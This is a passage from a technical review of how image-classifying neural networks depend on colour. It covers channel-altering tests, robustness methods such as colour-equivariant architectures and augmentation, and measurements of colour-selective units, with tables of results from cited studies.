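The drop in accuracy varies widely, even between networks that start out similarly accurate. Without green, VGG19's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points and GoogleNet's by 17. De and Pedersen tested only one trained copy of each network, so the difference could come from the architecture, the training recipe or the random initialisation.

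### Missing colours and misleading colours

The wrong answers in De and Pedersen's tests suggest that the networks failed because the new colours led them towards different answers, rather than because information was missing. When only the blue channel remained, the networks classified most images as underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When the researchers set every hue to red, the networks tended to choose classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine.

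Some image formats store a pixel as one brightness value and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which record how far blue and red differ from the brightness. In the usual eight-bit version, 128 means no difference. De and Pedersen set Cr to 0 and left Cb unchanged, which removes only half of the colour information but adds a strong tint. The grey pixel (140, 140, 140), for example, becomes the bluish green (0, 231, 140). The ResNet scored 39.4 per cent on these images and 67.4 per cent on greyscale ones, which contain no colour information. All 39 networks scored lower on the tinted images than on the greyscale ones.

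Part of that gap comes from lost shading, because the tint pushes some values past the limits of 0 and 255. But removing colour information without adding an overall tint supports the same conclusion. This can be done in the CIELAB colour system, where zero means no colour, by setting one of the two colour values to zero. The ResNet scored 72.0 per cent without the red–green value and 69.8 per cent without the blue–yellow one. Losing half of the colour information therefore lowered its score by 6 to 9 percentage points without an overall tint and by 39 with a strong one.

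Singh and colleagues found that all the networks they trained without altered colours were less accurate on images with rotated channels than on greyscale images, although rotation, unlike greyscale conversion, keeps every pixel value. But accuracy alone can't show how such a network responds to a school bus that rotation has turned violet. It might treat violet as evidence against "school bus", which would be genuine reliance on colour, or it might respond unpredictably because violet buses are unfamiliar.

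Greyscale tests have this problem too, though probably to a lesser degree. Before testing, De and Pedersen removed the 899 images without colour (1.8 per cent) from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. If the training set has a similar share, the networks were trained on thousands of greyscale photographs but hardly any with violet buses.

### Random mixtures of the channels

A more general alteration replaces each channel with a random mixture of all three. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed the new red value as

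$$R'=s\cdot\frac{\alpha_R R+\alpha_G G+\alpha_B B}{3}+b$$

and the new green and blue values in the same way, each with its own three weights. They drew all nine weights at random between 0 and 1 and applied the same nine to every pixel of an image. The scale $s$ and the bias $b$ adjust the picture's overall appearance.

Suppose the weights are (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) for the new red, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) for the new green and (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) for the new blue. With $s=2$ and $b=0$, the mustard pixel becomes light brown (172, 133, 103). The grey pixel (140, 140, 140) becomes pinkish (168, 131, 140), so the mixture also tints areas that had no colour.

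The table shows the accuracies when each test image got its own random weights, averaged over thirty trials.

| Dataset, with $s$ and $b$ | Network | Original | Mixed | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2, 0) | VGG16 | 93.6% | 75.9% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 (2, 0) | ResNet56 | 91.4% | 77.6% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (2, 0) | DenseNet121 | 92.7% | 56.5% | 39% |
| Caltech256 (1, 30) | VGG19 | 50.4% | 28.0% | 44% |
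| Caltech256 (1, 30) | ResNet18 | 66.7% | 41.6% | 38% |
| Caltech256 (1, 30) | DenseNet121 | 64.8% | 38.6% | 41% |
| Tiny ImageNet (1, 30) | VGG16 | 42.6% | 14.1% | 67% |
| Tiny ImageNet (1, 30) | ResNet101 | 59.2% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet (1, 30) | DenseNet121 | 62.5% | 31.1% | 50% |

Some of this damage may come from changes in brightness and contrast instead of colour. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average one half, so the mixture halves a pixel's brightness before the scale and bias are applied. On CIFAR-10, the scale of 2 restores the average. On the other two datasets, the scale is 1 and the bias is 30, so a pixel with an average value of 120 comes out at about 90, and a difference of 100 between two pixels shrinks to about 50.

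The losses were mostly larger on Caltech256 and Tiny ImageNet, the two datasets with reduced contrast. But these datasets also have 257 and 200 classes, compared with ten for CIFAR-10, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the number of classes alone could affect the size of the loss. Kantipudi and colleagues don't report a control that halves every channel and adds 30 without mixing the channels, so how much of the loss comes from colour is unknown for these two datasets.

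Even on CIFAR-10, the scale restores brightness only on average. For a grey pixel, the brightness of each new channel typically varies by about a third from one draw to the next. The training recipes for VGG16 and ResNet56 included a step that gives every image the same mean and contrast, which would cancel a uniform change in brightness. DenseNet121, whose recipe lists no such step, lost at least twice as many percentage points as either of the others. Preprocessing may therefore explain the difference between these networks better than architecture does.

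The score depends heavily on how the colour channels are mixed. Kantipudi and colleagues drew mixing weights thirty times, each time applying one set to the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and DenseNet121 scored from 38 to 78 per cent. A single altered test set can therefore make the same classifier look either robust or fragile.

Many of the wrong answers were confident, as with the network trained on green digits. One network identified a chimpanzee in the original photograph with 96 per cent confidence, but called it a gorilla with 91 per cent confidence after mixing. Another changed its answer from "automobile" to "truck" with up to 99.6 per cent confidence. In both cases the new answer is a category similar to the correct one.

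### Rotating the hue

Hue is a position on the colour circle, which runs from red through green and blue back to red. In the HSV colour system, turning the hue by 120 degrees is exactly the channel rotation that makes mustard turquoise, and turning it by 240 degrees makes mustard violet. Testing other angles shows how a classifier responds to smaller shifts.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compared seven copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, trained on ImageNet in different ways. Three of the copies learned partly by imitating the outputs of a teacher network. One teacher had been trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so records no colour.

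| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Mean over ten hue rotations | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 84% |
| With random noise added to the images | 74.4% | 62.6% | 84% |
| With extra copies of the images in the styles of paintings | 72.2% | 62.3% | 86% |
| With a teacher trained on event-camera recordings | 69.7% | 65.4% | 94% |
| With a teacher trained on outlines | 71.1% | 66.1% | 93% |
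| With a teacher trained on imitation event data | 71.8% | 58.4% | 81% |
| On adversarially altered images | 66.0% | 50.6% | 77% |

The standard network's accuracy fell sharply below its average at certain angles of hue rotation. On greyscale images it scored 62.4 per cent, close to its hue-rotation average. The network with the event-camera teacher scored higher on greyscale images, at 64.6 per cent, but was somewhat less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs.

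The adversarially trained network was the most sensitive of the seven to hue, although it had been trained to withstand changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value. A hue rotation can change the values of a vivid pixel by well over 100, far outside that range. A network that withstands small changes in every pixel value can therefore still be sensitive to a large change in colour, even one that leaves all the outlines in place.

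The researchers in this section tested only convolutional networks, and Kihara and colleagues name vision transformers as a next step. Scimeca and colleagues trained a vision transformer on coloured shapes, and it relied entirely on colour, so there is no reason to assume that transformers avoid the problem.

### Colour shifts from real equipment

Real cameras rarely change colours enough to make a bus look violet. De and Pedersen list faulty sensors, colour filters and later image processing as natural sources of colour changes, and their tests included some milder changes. Reducing each picture to 64 colours lowered the ResNet's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Limiting each picture to the colours that newspaper printing can reproduce lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for EfficientNet-B7, 6.7 for the ResNet and 18.3 for AlexNet.

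A solar prominence detector shows how a model used in scientific work can come to depend on colour channels. Prominences are clouds of relatively cool gas suspended in the Sun's hot outer atmosphere. Birch, Régnier and Morton (2026), in *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations*, trained a YOLOv5 object detector on 70 per cent of 2,924 labelled images from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory. The telescope measures only brightness at one ultraviolet wavelength, and a colour map, which is a fixed table, assigns a colour to each brightness. In this map, the red channel shows nearly everything, the green channel mostly shows the brighter regions and the blue channel shows only the very brightest.

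On ordinary test images, the detector found 75 per cent of the labelled prominences, and 68 per cent of its detections were correct. Nothing in these scores indicated a problem. Birch and colleagues then altered 15 test images. The detector still found some prominences when they copied the red channel into all three channels, but it found none when they copied green or blue. This is unsurprising because the green and blue channels contain too little of the faint material.

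Reordering the channels was more revealing because it preserves all the information. The detector did best when red stayed first and worst when all three channels moved and the two with the least information came first. It had learned to detect prominences mainly from the first channel. Fifteen images are too few for precise rates, but the pattern agrees with the copying test.

Birch and colleagues had tried to prevent this by randomly changing the hue during training. The attempt may have failed because YOLOv5's standard code multiplies the hue angle by a random factor. Red has an angle near zero, so multiplying it changes almost nothing, and the detector may have been trained only on reddish prominences.

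The detector also made more false detections on recent images, which have lower contrast because the telescope's sensor has aged. Because the colour map turns brightness into colour, dimmer images also have a different balance of red, green and blue. The 15 images can't show whether the colour change or the loss of detail caused the extra errors.

One of the channel orders that Birch and colleagues tried put blue first and red last, as in the OpenCV mix-up that Birchfield describes. The detector still found some prominences with that order, so a user who made this mistake would get plausible but poorer detections.

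## Training methods and architectures that reduce reliance on colour

Adding channel-mixed copies of photographs to the training set restores most of the accuracy that a classifier loses on such images. When Kantipudi and colleagues trained DenseNet121 this way, its accuracy on mixed CIFAR-10 images rose from 56.5 to 88.7 per cent, while its accuracy on the originals fell from 92.7 to 90.6 per cent. The mixed images must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. The original network misclassified many of them because it had not been trained on images with altered colours.

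### Recoloured training images

The linear model suggests that this works by penalising the random differences between channel weights that would otherwise survive training. When recoloured copies keep their original labels, any change in the output caused by these differences raises the loss.

Across nine combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on mixed images rose by an average of 20 percentage points. (The 63 per cent in the paper's impact statement is a relative increase.) Accuracy on the original images changed by no more than about 2 points. However, the researchers altered the test images in the same way as the training images, so these scores don't show whether the networks could handle other colour changes.

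Singh and colleagues tested networks on some changes that were not in their training. They took an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ordinary photographs, with or without colour jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation, contrast and brightness. They trained a third version with jitter and random reordering of the channels, then trained it again on ordinary colours only.

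| Dataset | Further training | Original | Greyscale | Channels rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary colours | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Birds | Colour jitter | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Birds | Jitter and reordering, then ordinary colours | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Flowers | Ordinary colours | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Flowers | Colour jitter | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Flowers | Jitter and reordering, then ordinary colours | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

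The third version was trained with random channel reordering, which includes the channel rotation used in the test, so greyscale images are the fairer comparison for it. On birds, it scored far higher on images with rotated channels than on greyscale images. It probably still used colour differences within each image but depended less on which channel carried them. It also remained robust after the second round of training, much as the effects of early greyscale training can last.

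This lowered the bird classifier's ordinary accuracy by 6 points and the flower classifier's by almost nothing. Colour may carry information about bird species that shape does not.

### Removing channels at random

Another method sets whole input channels to zero at random during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Suppose that the linear model loses each channel with probability $p$, and that the remaining values are divided by $1-p$ to keep the average input the same. The expected loss for one example is then

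$$\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2+\tfrac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_c w_c^2x_c^2$$

The second term acts like weight decay and favours sharing weight between channels. For the pure yellow pixel with $p=0.2$, it pulls the red and green weights to 0.44 each, whatever their starting values. The blue weight keeps its starting value, because yellow contains no blue to remove.

De La Comble and Prepin's *Efficient transfer learning for multi-channel convolutional neural networks* applies the method to object detectors that were pretrained on colour photographs and receive extra channels besides red, green and blue. Without it, on street scenes with three infrared channels, the detector's score from infrared alone was 57.5 per cent below that of a detector trained only on infrared. Dropping channels 30 per cent of the time, with red, green and blue always dropped together, cut this shortfall to 0.3 per cent and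 raised the score with all channels present from 21.5 to 24.4. The detector had apparently learned little from the infrared because it could already reduce its errors using the colour channels.

On a dataset with a depth channel, the same method cut the shortfall from 44 to 0.4 per cent but did not improve the overall score. De La Comble and Prepin found that depth could correct few of the errors that a colour-only detector made. The red, green and blue channels of a photograph also carry much of the same information, so dropping individual channels during training might help a classifier cope when one is missing without making it more accurate on ordinary images. The experiments don't test this because they scored the three colours only as a group.

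Elavarthi and colleagues combined channel removal with greyscale. They added a fourth input channel, a greyscale weighted average of the three colour channels, and a layer that sometimes sets the colour channels to zero, so that the network has to classify from brightness alone. They report a significant improvement, but the table of accuracies they refer to is missing from the paper, so the size of the gain is unknown.

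A coloured digit's brightness still depends on its colour after conversion to greyscale. With the standard weights, a stroke of value 255 becomes 150 if green, 76 if red and 29 if blue. A network trained on green digits would therefore have to recognise much fainter red and blue ones.

### Normalisation layers

Changing how a network rescales its activations also helps with unfamiliar colours. Elavarthi and colleagues compared batch normalisation, which relies on averages stored during training, with two alternatives. Instance normalisation rescales each feature map using the image's own values, and layer normalisation does the same for all of a layer's activations together. The table shows accuracies for networks trained only on green images.

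| Normalisation | Digits, one random channel | Digits, three bands | Clothing, one random channel | Clothing, three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 40% | 21% | 49% | 25% |
| Instance | 50% | 43% | 57% | 49% |
| Layer | 56% | 47% | 61% | 62% |

Layer normalisation is at best a partial remedy. Even with it, judging by the digit scores, the network classified only about a third of the red and blue digits correctly. Training on digits in randomly chosen channels raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

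Elavarthi and colleagues did not test why the methods differ. Stored averages are one possible reason, since they caused the failures that Wang and colleagues found in grey-trained detectors. But those detectors, unlike the green-trained networks, had already learned colour-comparing kernels from colour photographs.

### Sharing filters across hues

Colour-equivariant networks build the relation between colours into the architecture. A network is invariant to a hue change if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its activations change in a predictable way. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) achieved equivariance by making several copies of each first-layer filter and rotating their weights around the colour circle.

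With three copies, each turn is 120 degrees and moves each weight to the next colour channel. The table shows a one-pixel filter that subtracts blue from red, before the ReLU.

| Copy | Weights | Mustard (200, 180, 40) | Turquoise (40, 200, 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, −1) | 160 | −140 |
| Turned by 120° | (−1, 1, 0) | −20 | 160 |
| Turned by 240° | (0, −1, 1) | −140 | −20 |

Changing the hue from mustard to turquoise moves every response down one row, and the response in the last row moves to the top. The network learns only one set of weights, but a pattern learned in one colour produces the same response in another row when its hue rotates.

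Later layers preserve this order. If $f(r)$ is the activation in row $r$, the next layer computes

$$g(k)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}f(r)\,v(r-k)$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $r-k$ wraps around at the end. Moving all the values of $f$ by one row therefore moves $g$ by one row too. Near the output, the network takes the maximum over the rows, which makes its answer invariant to these hue turns.

When Lengyel and colleagues removed that last step, the network was as sensitive to hue as an ordinary ResNet. Keeping colour information in an orderly form does not by itself make a network robust to hue changes, because the final classifier can still learn to rely on particular colours.

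On flowers, they also compare the architecture with augmentation, including AugMix, a general method that combines several altered versions of an image.

| Network and training | Ordinary flowers | Average over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 75.5% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-18, colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| Equivariant, colour jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% |

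AugMix made the network more accurate on unaltered flower images but barely improved its accuracy on hue-shifted ones, so varied training images are not enough unless their hue varies too. Without jitter, the equivariant network did well only near hue rotations of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and adding jitter improved its accuracy at the angles in between. The fully equivariant network needs nearly three times as many multiplications as the standard one, even with a similar number of weights.

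At other angles, the filter copies no longer match a hue-shifted image exactly. Turning the filter weights (1, 0, 0) by 60 degrees gives about (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but an image can't contain a negative amount of blue, so a real hue shift forces such values back into range. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, avoided this by making hue-shifted copies of the image instead of the filters, which reduced the mismatch more than a thousandfold. The approximate match had already given most of the benefit in a test on computer-generated shapes in unfamiliar hues, where the error was 51 per cent for an ordinary network, 0.6 per cent with four copies of the filters and zero with four copies of the image.

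### Saturation, brightness and hospital slides

Hue forms a circle, but saturation and luminance (lightness) have a minimum and a maximum. The 2024 design shifts them and sets any value that passes a limit to that limit. Raising a saturation of 0.8 by 0.5 therefore gives 1, and lowering the result by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the shift cannot be undone. Yang, Xu and colleagues solved this in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) by placing the range on a circle, where each value between the extremes appears twice. Going past the maximum then leads back down through the same values, and no information is lost.

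An ordinary ResNet had an error rate of 55.4 per cent on computer-generated shapes with random shifts in hue, saturation and luminance. The 2024 design had an error rate of 9.8 per cent, and the new one made no errors. The 2024 version tested handled only hue and saturation, so the luminance shifts may have caused some of its errors. A perfect score is also easier to reach on this test because the correct answer doesn't depend on colour.

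In a harder test, the networks trained on images of tissue slides from three hospitals and then classified images from another, whose equipment and procedures produced different colours.

| Network | Equivariant to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nothing | 28.9% |
| Lengyel and colleagues' design | Hue | 28.8% |
| 2024 design | Hue | 27.5% |
| 2024 design | Saturation | 16.1% |
| 2026 design | Saturation | 12.1% |
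| 2026 design | Luminance | 21.9% |
| 2026 design | Hue, saturation and luminance | 20.0% |

Equivariance to hue barely helped, while equivariance to saturation more than halved the error. This suggests that differences in saturation were a major cause of the failures, and the dataset's statistics confirm that saturation varies unevenly. A network equivariant to all three properties did worse than one equivariant to saturation alone. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to a network having room for fewer filters when each filter needs more copies. Another reason could be that the hue contains useful information.

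Augmentation sometimes works as well as these architectures. A ResNet trained with AugMix had an error rate of 35.5 per cent on Caltech-101 object photographs with reduced saturation, compared with 40.0 per cent for the best version of the 2026 design. The 2026 design did better on pets.

### Edge-detecting units

In an ordinary first-layer unit, changes in different channels can cancel. At a boundary between pure red and pure green, the red value falls as the green value rises, so a unit that weights both channels equally responds as if there were no boundary.

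Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced these units with

$$a(p)=b+\sum_c\alpha_c\left|\sum_u w(u)\big(x_c(p+u)-\bar x_c(p)\big)\right|$$

Here $\bar x_c(p)$ is the average of channel $c$ over the patch at $p$, and $\alpha_c$ is a positive weight. Subtracting the average removes uniform colour. The spatial weights $w(u)$ are the same for every channel, and the absolute value prevents opposite changes from cancelling.

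The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies averaged over ten runs. The augmented networks trained on the same kind of colour shifts as those in the last column.

| Network | Original | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Standard, augmented | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| Edge units, augmented | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |

A photographic negative reverses every difference between neighbouring pixels, and the absolute value cancels the reversal, so the units' robustness to negatives follows from the formula. Le and Kayal changed only the first layer, so the result still shows that most of the standard network's loss on negatives depends on what its first layer passes on.

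Augmentation seems to work mainly in later layers. In the network with edge units, augmentation hardly changed how accurately or consistently those units detected edges of different colours, yet accuracy on colour-shifted images rose by 7 points. Le and Kayal conclude that the later layers learn to handle variation that the first layer does not remove.

### What invariance costs

A network that ignores colour cannot do tasks where colour is part of the answer. Lengyel and colleagues showed this by training networks to classify digits by both number and colour, with few examples for many of the 30 combinations. An equivariant network scored 91 per cent without a final maximum over hues and 29 per cent with it. An ordinary network scored 72 per cent on colour images and 24 per cent on greyscale ones.

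A network that takes the maximum over 120-degree hue rotations cannot tell a ripe red fruit from an unripe green one of the same shape on a grey background, because pure red and pure green are 120 degrees apart in hue. It can still use the contrast between two colours in one picture, because a rotation shifts both hues by the same angle. This may be useful for tissue slides, where a network could ignore an overall colour cast and still compare differently stained parts.

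Classifiers can label many photograph collections almost as accurately without colour. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that, on six such collections, ResNets trained on greyscale images had error rates within 1.2 percentage points of those trained in colour. CIConv, a first layer designed to ignore changes in lighting, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71 to 39 per cent in Lengyel and colleagues' tests. Greyscale training barely lowered accuracy on the same dataset, so most of CIConv's loss probably came from something other than the missing colour.

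Whether colour invariance improves accuracy depends on how reliably colour indicates the class. In another experiment, Lengyel and colleagues gave each digit its own typical hue and varied how far individual examples strayed from it. The equivariant network was more accurate without the final maximum when hues stayed close to their typical values. The invariant version, which includes the maximum, was more accurate once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48 degrees.

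## Measurements of colour sensitivity inside trained networks

About half of AlexNet's first-layer kernels respond mainly to colour, although colour differences account for only about a tenth of the variance in ImageNet photographs. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, reports this from 35 copies of the network, which differ because training involves random steps. Studies of this kind measure the network's units directly, whereas tests with recoloured images record only its output.

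### Edges and colour contrasts in the first layer

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that the first layer of every vision model its authors had examined consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Gabor filters are striped kernels that respond to edges of one orientation and usually have little colour. Colour-contrast detectors tend to look like blurred patches of two contrasting colours.

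Flachot classified kernels as colour or brightness kernels by an angle, which ranges from 0 degrees for a kernel that responds only to colour differences to 90 degrees for one that responds only to brightness. Kernels below 45 degrees count as colour kernels. If brightness is the plain average of the three channels, the weights (1, 0, −1) have an angle of 0 degrees and (1, 1, 1) an angle of 90. A kernel that uses only the red channel has an angle of about 35 degrees, so it counts as a colour kernel even though grey images activate it.

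The colour kernels tended to line up with the two main directions of colour variation in the training photographs, but the pattern was broad and visible only when Flachot pooled all 35 networks. The photographs evidently make kernels tuned to certain contrasts more likely, but any single network's kernels also depend heavily on chance.

AlexNet's early layers have two separate halves, because its designers split the network between two processors. In 32 of the 35 copies, colour kernels were concentrated in one half and brightness kernels in the other more than chance would explain. Copies that separated the two kinds more cleanly were slightly more accurate, but accuracy varied by less than half a per cent across all 35.

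### Colour opponency in two small units

A colour-opponent unit's activation rises above a baseline for some colours and falls below it for others. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) uses the unit's activation for a black image as the baseline.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unit A reads one pixel with weights (1, −1, 0) and a bias of 0.5. Unit B also reads the pixel to the right, with the opposite weights, (−1, 1, 0), and has the same bias. After the ReLU, their activations are:

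| Left and right pixels | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red, red | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, green | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Green, red | 0 | 0 |
| White, black | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unit A is single-opponent, because a uniform patch of red or green changes its activation. Unit B is double-opponent and responds only where the two colours meet. Neither responds to the edge between white and black.

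The bias matters for detecting opponency. Without it, unit A's baseline would be zero, and the ReLU would hide the effect of green.

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found that double-opponent kernels gradually replace single-opponent ones in later layers. In AlexNet, whose first kernels are 11 pixels wide, many are double-opponent from the first layer. The first kernels of VGG-16 and VGG-19 are much smaller and mostly respond to a single hue, and double-opponent kernels become common only in the fourth layer. Flachot and Gegenfurtner conclude that size is the deciding factor, since double-opponent kernels appear once a unit covers about ten pixels.

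### Three measures of colour in hidden units

Rafegas and colleagues measured how colourful the image patches are that activate a unit most. (Studies of this kind count all the units that share a kernel as one.) They took up to 100 such patches for each unit and averaged them, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. They then found the direction $v$ along which the colours in this average patch vary most, and compared it with the brightness axis $b$. The colour selectivity index is the angle between the two, divided by 90 degrees:

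$$\alpha=\frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\frac{b\cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}$$

An average patch that varies only from dark to light has an index of 0, and one that varies only in colour has an index of 1. In VGG-M, 40 per cent of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in the three deeper convolutional layers.

Flachot points out that the index can understate or overstate a unit's colour sensitivity. If a unit responds to objects of many colours, their average is greyish and the index is low, even if each colour matters. A unit that detects only the shape of a school bus could have a high index, because nearly all the buses in its patches are yellow.

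Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each unit's average activation on colour photographs with its average on greyscale copies. They called a unit colour-sensitive if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1 per cent of the units in every layer met this test.

The cutoff largely explains why the share is so low and constant. If the differences in a layer follow a bell curve around zero, about 5 per cent of them exceed two standard deviations. Doubling every unit's sensitivity would also double the cutoff, so the share would stay the same. Flachot suggests that the share is also low because the test photographs showed classes without a characteristic colour, such as aeroplanes and sheep.

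Engilberge and colleagues also report that the average size of the difference falls with depth. This seems to contradict Flachot and Gegenfurtner, who found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They took the training patch that most activated a unit, divided it into segments by colour, and changed the hue and chroma (strength of colour) of one segment at a time, keeping the shapes and shading the same.

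Both results can be true of the same network, because Engilberge and colleagues averaged over all the images, while Flachot and Gegenfurtner tested each unit on the kind of image it responds to. Suppose a deep unit responds to one image in a hundred, and its activation on that image falls from 10 to 0 when the image turns grey. Its average change over all images is 0.1. A first-layer unit whose activation falls from 5 to 4 on every image has an average change of 1, ten times as large, although it depends less on colour.

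| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafegas and colleagues' index | Colours in the average of a unit's top patches | Units that respond to several colours | Share falls from 40% to about 20% |
| Engilberge and colleagues' share | Colour and greyscale images, relative to the layer's spread | Differences between layers | Constant at about 7% |
| Engilberge and colleagues' average | Colour and greyscale images | Strong responses to rare images | Falls |
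| Flachot and Gegenfurtner's tuning | Versions of a unit's top patch with altered colours | Responses to other patches | High in the last convolutional layer |

The measures therefore mostly count different things, but all of them show that colour still affects some units in the deep layers. They don't support the idea that a network uses colour only in its early layers.

A deep unit's response to colour can also depend on the shape in which it appears. Taylor and Xu's *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* found that colour and form become more entangled in higher layers. The effect was much weaker in networks with random weights, and it was just as strong in a network trained on objects without their natural colours. Engilberge and colleagues found some colour-sensitive units that did not respond at all to plain coloured images, presumably because these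 contained no shapes or textures.

### Preferred hues and wrong hues

Engilberge and colleagues gave their networks 100 uniformly coloured images that covered the colour circle, and the activation of most colour-sensitive units peaked at only one or two hues. Some units responded to every hue except one. A unit in VGG-19's last convolutional layer responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were all from the bus class.

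In Flachot and Gegenfurtner's networks, the preferred hues were spread widely in the early layers and narrowed to an orange-blue axis in the late ones. The training photographs are a likely cause. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the objects in several image collections are overwhelmingly orangish. Harris and colleagues tested the effect of the data by rotating the hue of every training image by 90 degrees. Many units in the networks trained on the original images responded most to orange-red. In the networks trained on the rotated images, that preference shifted by exactly 90 degrees, to green.

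Results from Flachot and Gegenfurtner's method also help explain why rotating the colour channels does more damage than removing colour. Flachot reports that a segment in the wrong hue usually lowers a unit's activation more than the same segment in grey. For such units, a violet school bus produces a lower activation than a grey one, so the wrong colour counts as evidence against the object.

The networks' accuracy followed the same pattern and was lowest for hues about 90 degrees from the original, where it fell below the greyscale score. The opposite hue, at 180 degrees, may reduce accuracy less because some units respond to two hues, usually opposite each other.

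### Opponent units in a narrow layer

A network's architecture can affect how many of its units are colour-opponent. Harris and colleagues trained 300 small networks on CIFAR-10, each with 1 to 32 kernels in its second layer and up to four more convolutional layers after it. They recorded each unit's activation for uniform colours and for grey stripes. The narrower the second layer, the larger the share of colour-opponent units in it, up to nearly 100 per cent, and the smaller the share in the next layer. The most common contrast was between green and magenta (red plus blue).

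Harris and colleagues suggest that a network with a narrow layer has to learn an efficient code for colour. Opponency would help because one unit can represent two colours that would otherwise need separate units. Unit A's activation, for example, rises for red and falls for green.

Several control experiments suggest that this depends on colour being useful for the task:

- When the researchers shuffled the colour channels of the training images at random, most colour opponency disappeared, but units that compared light and dark areas remained.
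- Networks trained to read house numbers, for which colour hardly matters, had few colour-opponent units, and narrowing the layer added only slightly to them.
- On ImageNet, the share rose only in the narrowest layers and was lower overall.

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret, because those networks reached an accuracy of only 5 to 20 per cent and may not have learned enough to show the effect. Image size probably doesn't explain the low share of opponent units, because networks trained on scene photographs of the same resolution had many more of them. Those networks had only six classes to distinguish and were up to 80 per cent accurate.

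Harris and colleagues found no opponent units in networks with random weights and conclude that training creates them. This control is weaker if the biases started at zero, as they often do, because black would then produce zero activation throughout the network, and no colour can push a ReLU's output below zero. In a better control, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. This produced some opponent units, but they were not concentrated in the narrow layer.

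The test uses only uniform colours and grey stripes. Unit B stays at its baseline for all of them, so the test would wrongly count a purely double-opponent unit as unresponsive.

### Colour categories and human judgement

Training a network to recognise objects can lead it to group colours much as people do. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and replaced only the output layer. They trained the new layer to sort pictures of coloured words into four to nine classes, each with a narrow band of hues, and then tested it on every hue.

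About seven borders between colour classes stayed roughly where they were when the training bands moved. If the network's activations changed evenly around the colour circle, the borders would have moved with the bands. The result was closer to a simulated network with fixed categories (an overlap of 74 per cent) than to one with moving borders (48 per cent). A separate search that started from random borders arrived at nearly the same places; the main exception was the border between green and turquoise. Ten people who did a similar colour-matching task had largely similar borders.

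The colour categories depend on the task as well as the images. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, the borders between categories no longer resembled human ones. But the distribution of colours in ImageNet may explain part of the result, because a simple clustering of those colours produced some of the same borders.

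Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They showed people two pairs of colours and asked which pair was more alike. For each network, they chose the pair whose two colours produced more similar late-layer activations. Random guessing would match the majority's choice half the time.

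| Method | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% |
| Convolutional network (ResNet) | 56.5% |
| Network trained to copy artistic styles | 66.0% |
| Wavelet model | 71.0% |
| Distance in a colour space based on human vision | 73.0% |

The wavelet model applies fixed filters and learns nothing from labelled objects. Its advantage comes partly from how Nadler and colleagues chose the colours. Of the 200 pairs, they picked 140 because the wavelet model and the convolutional network disagreed about them most. In comparisons using only these pairs, the convolutional network agreed with people only 40.6 per cent of the time. When at least one pair came from the other 60, it agreed 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for the wavelet model. The two models' agreement with people would probably differ less for colours chosen at random.

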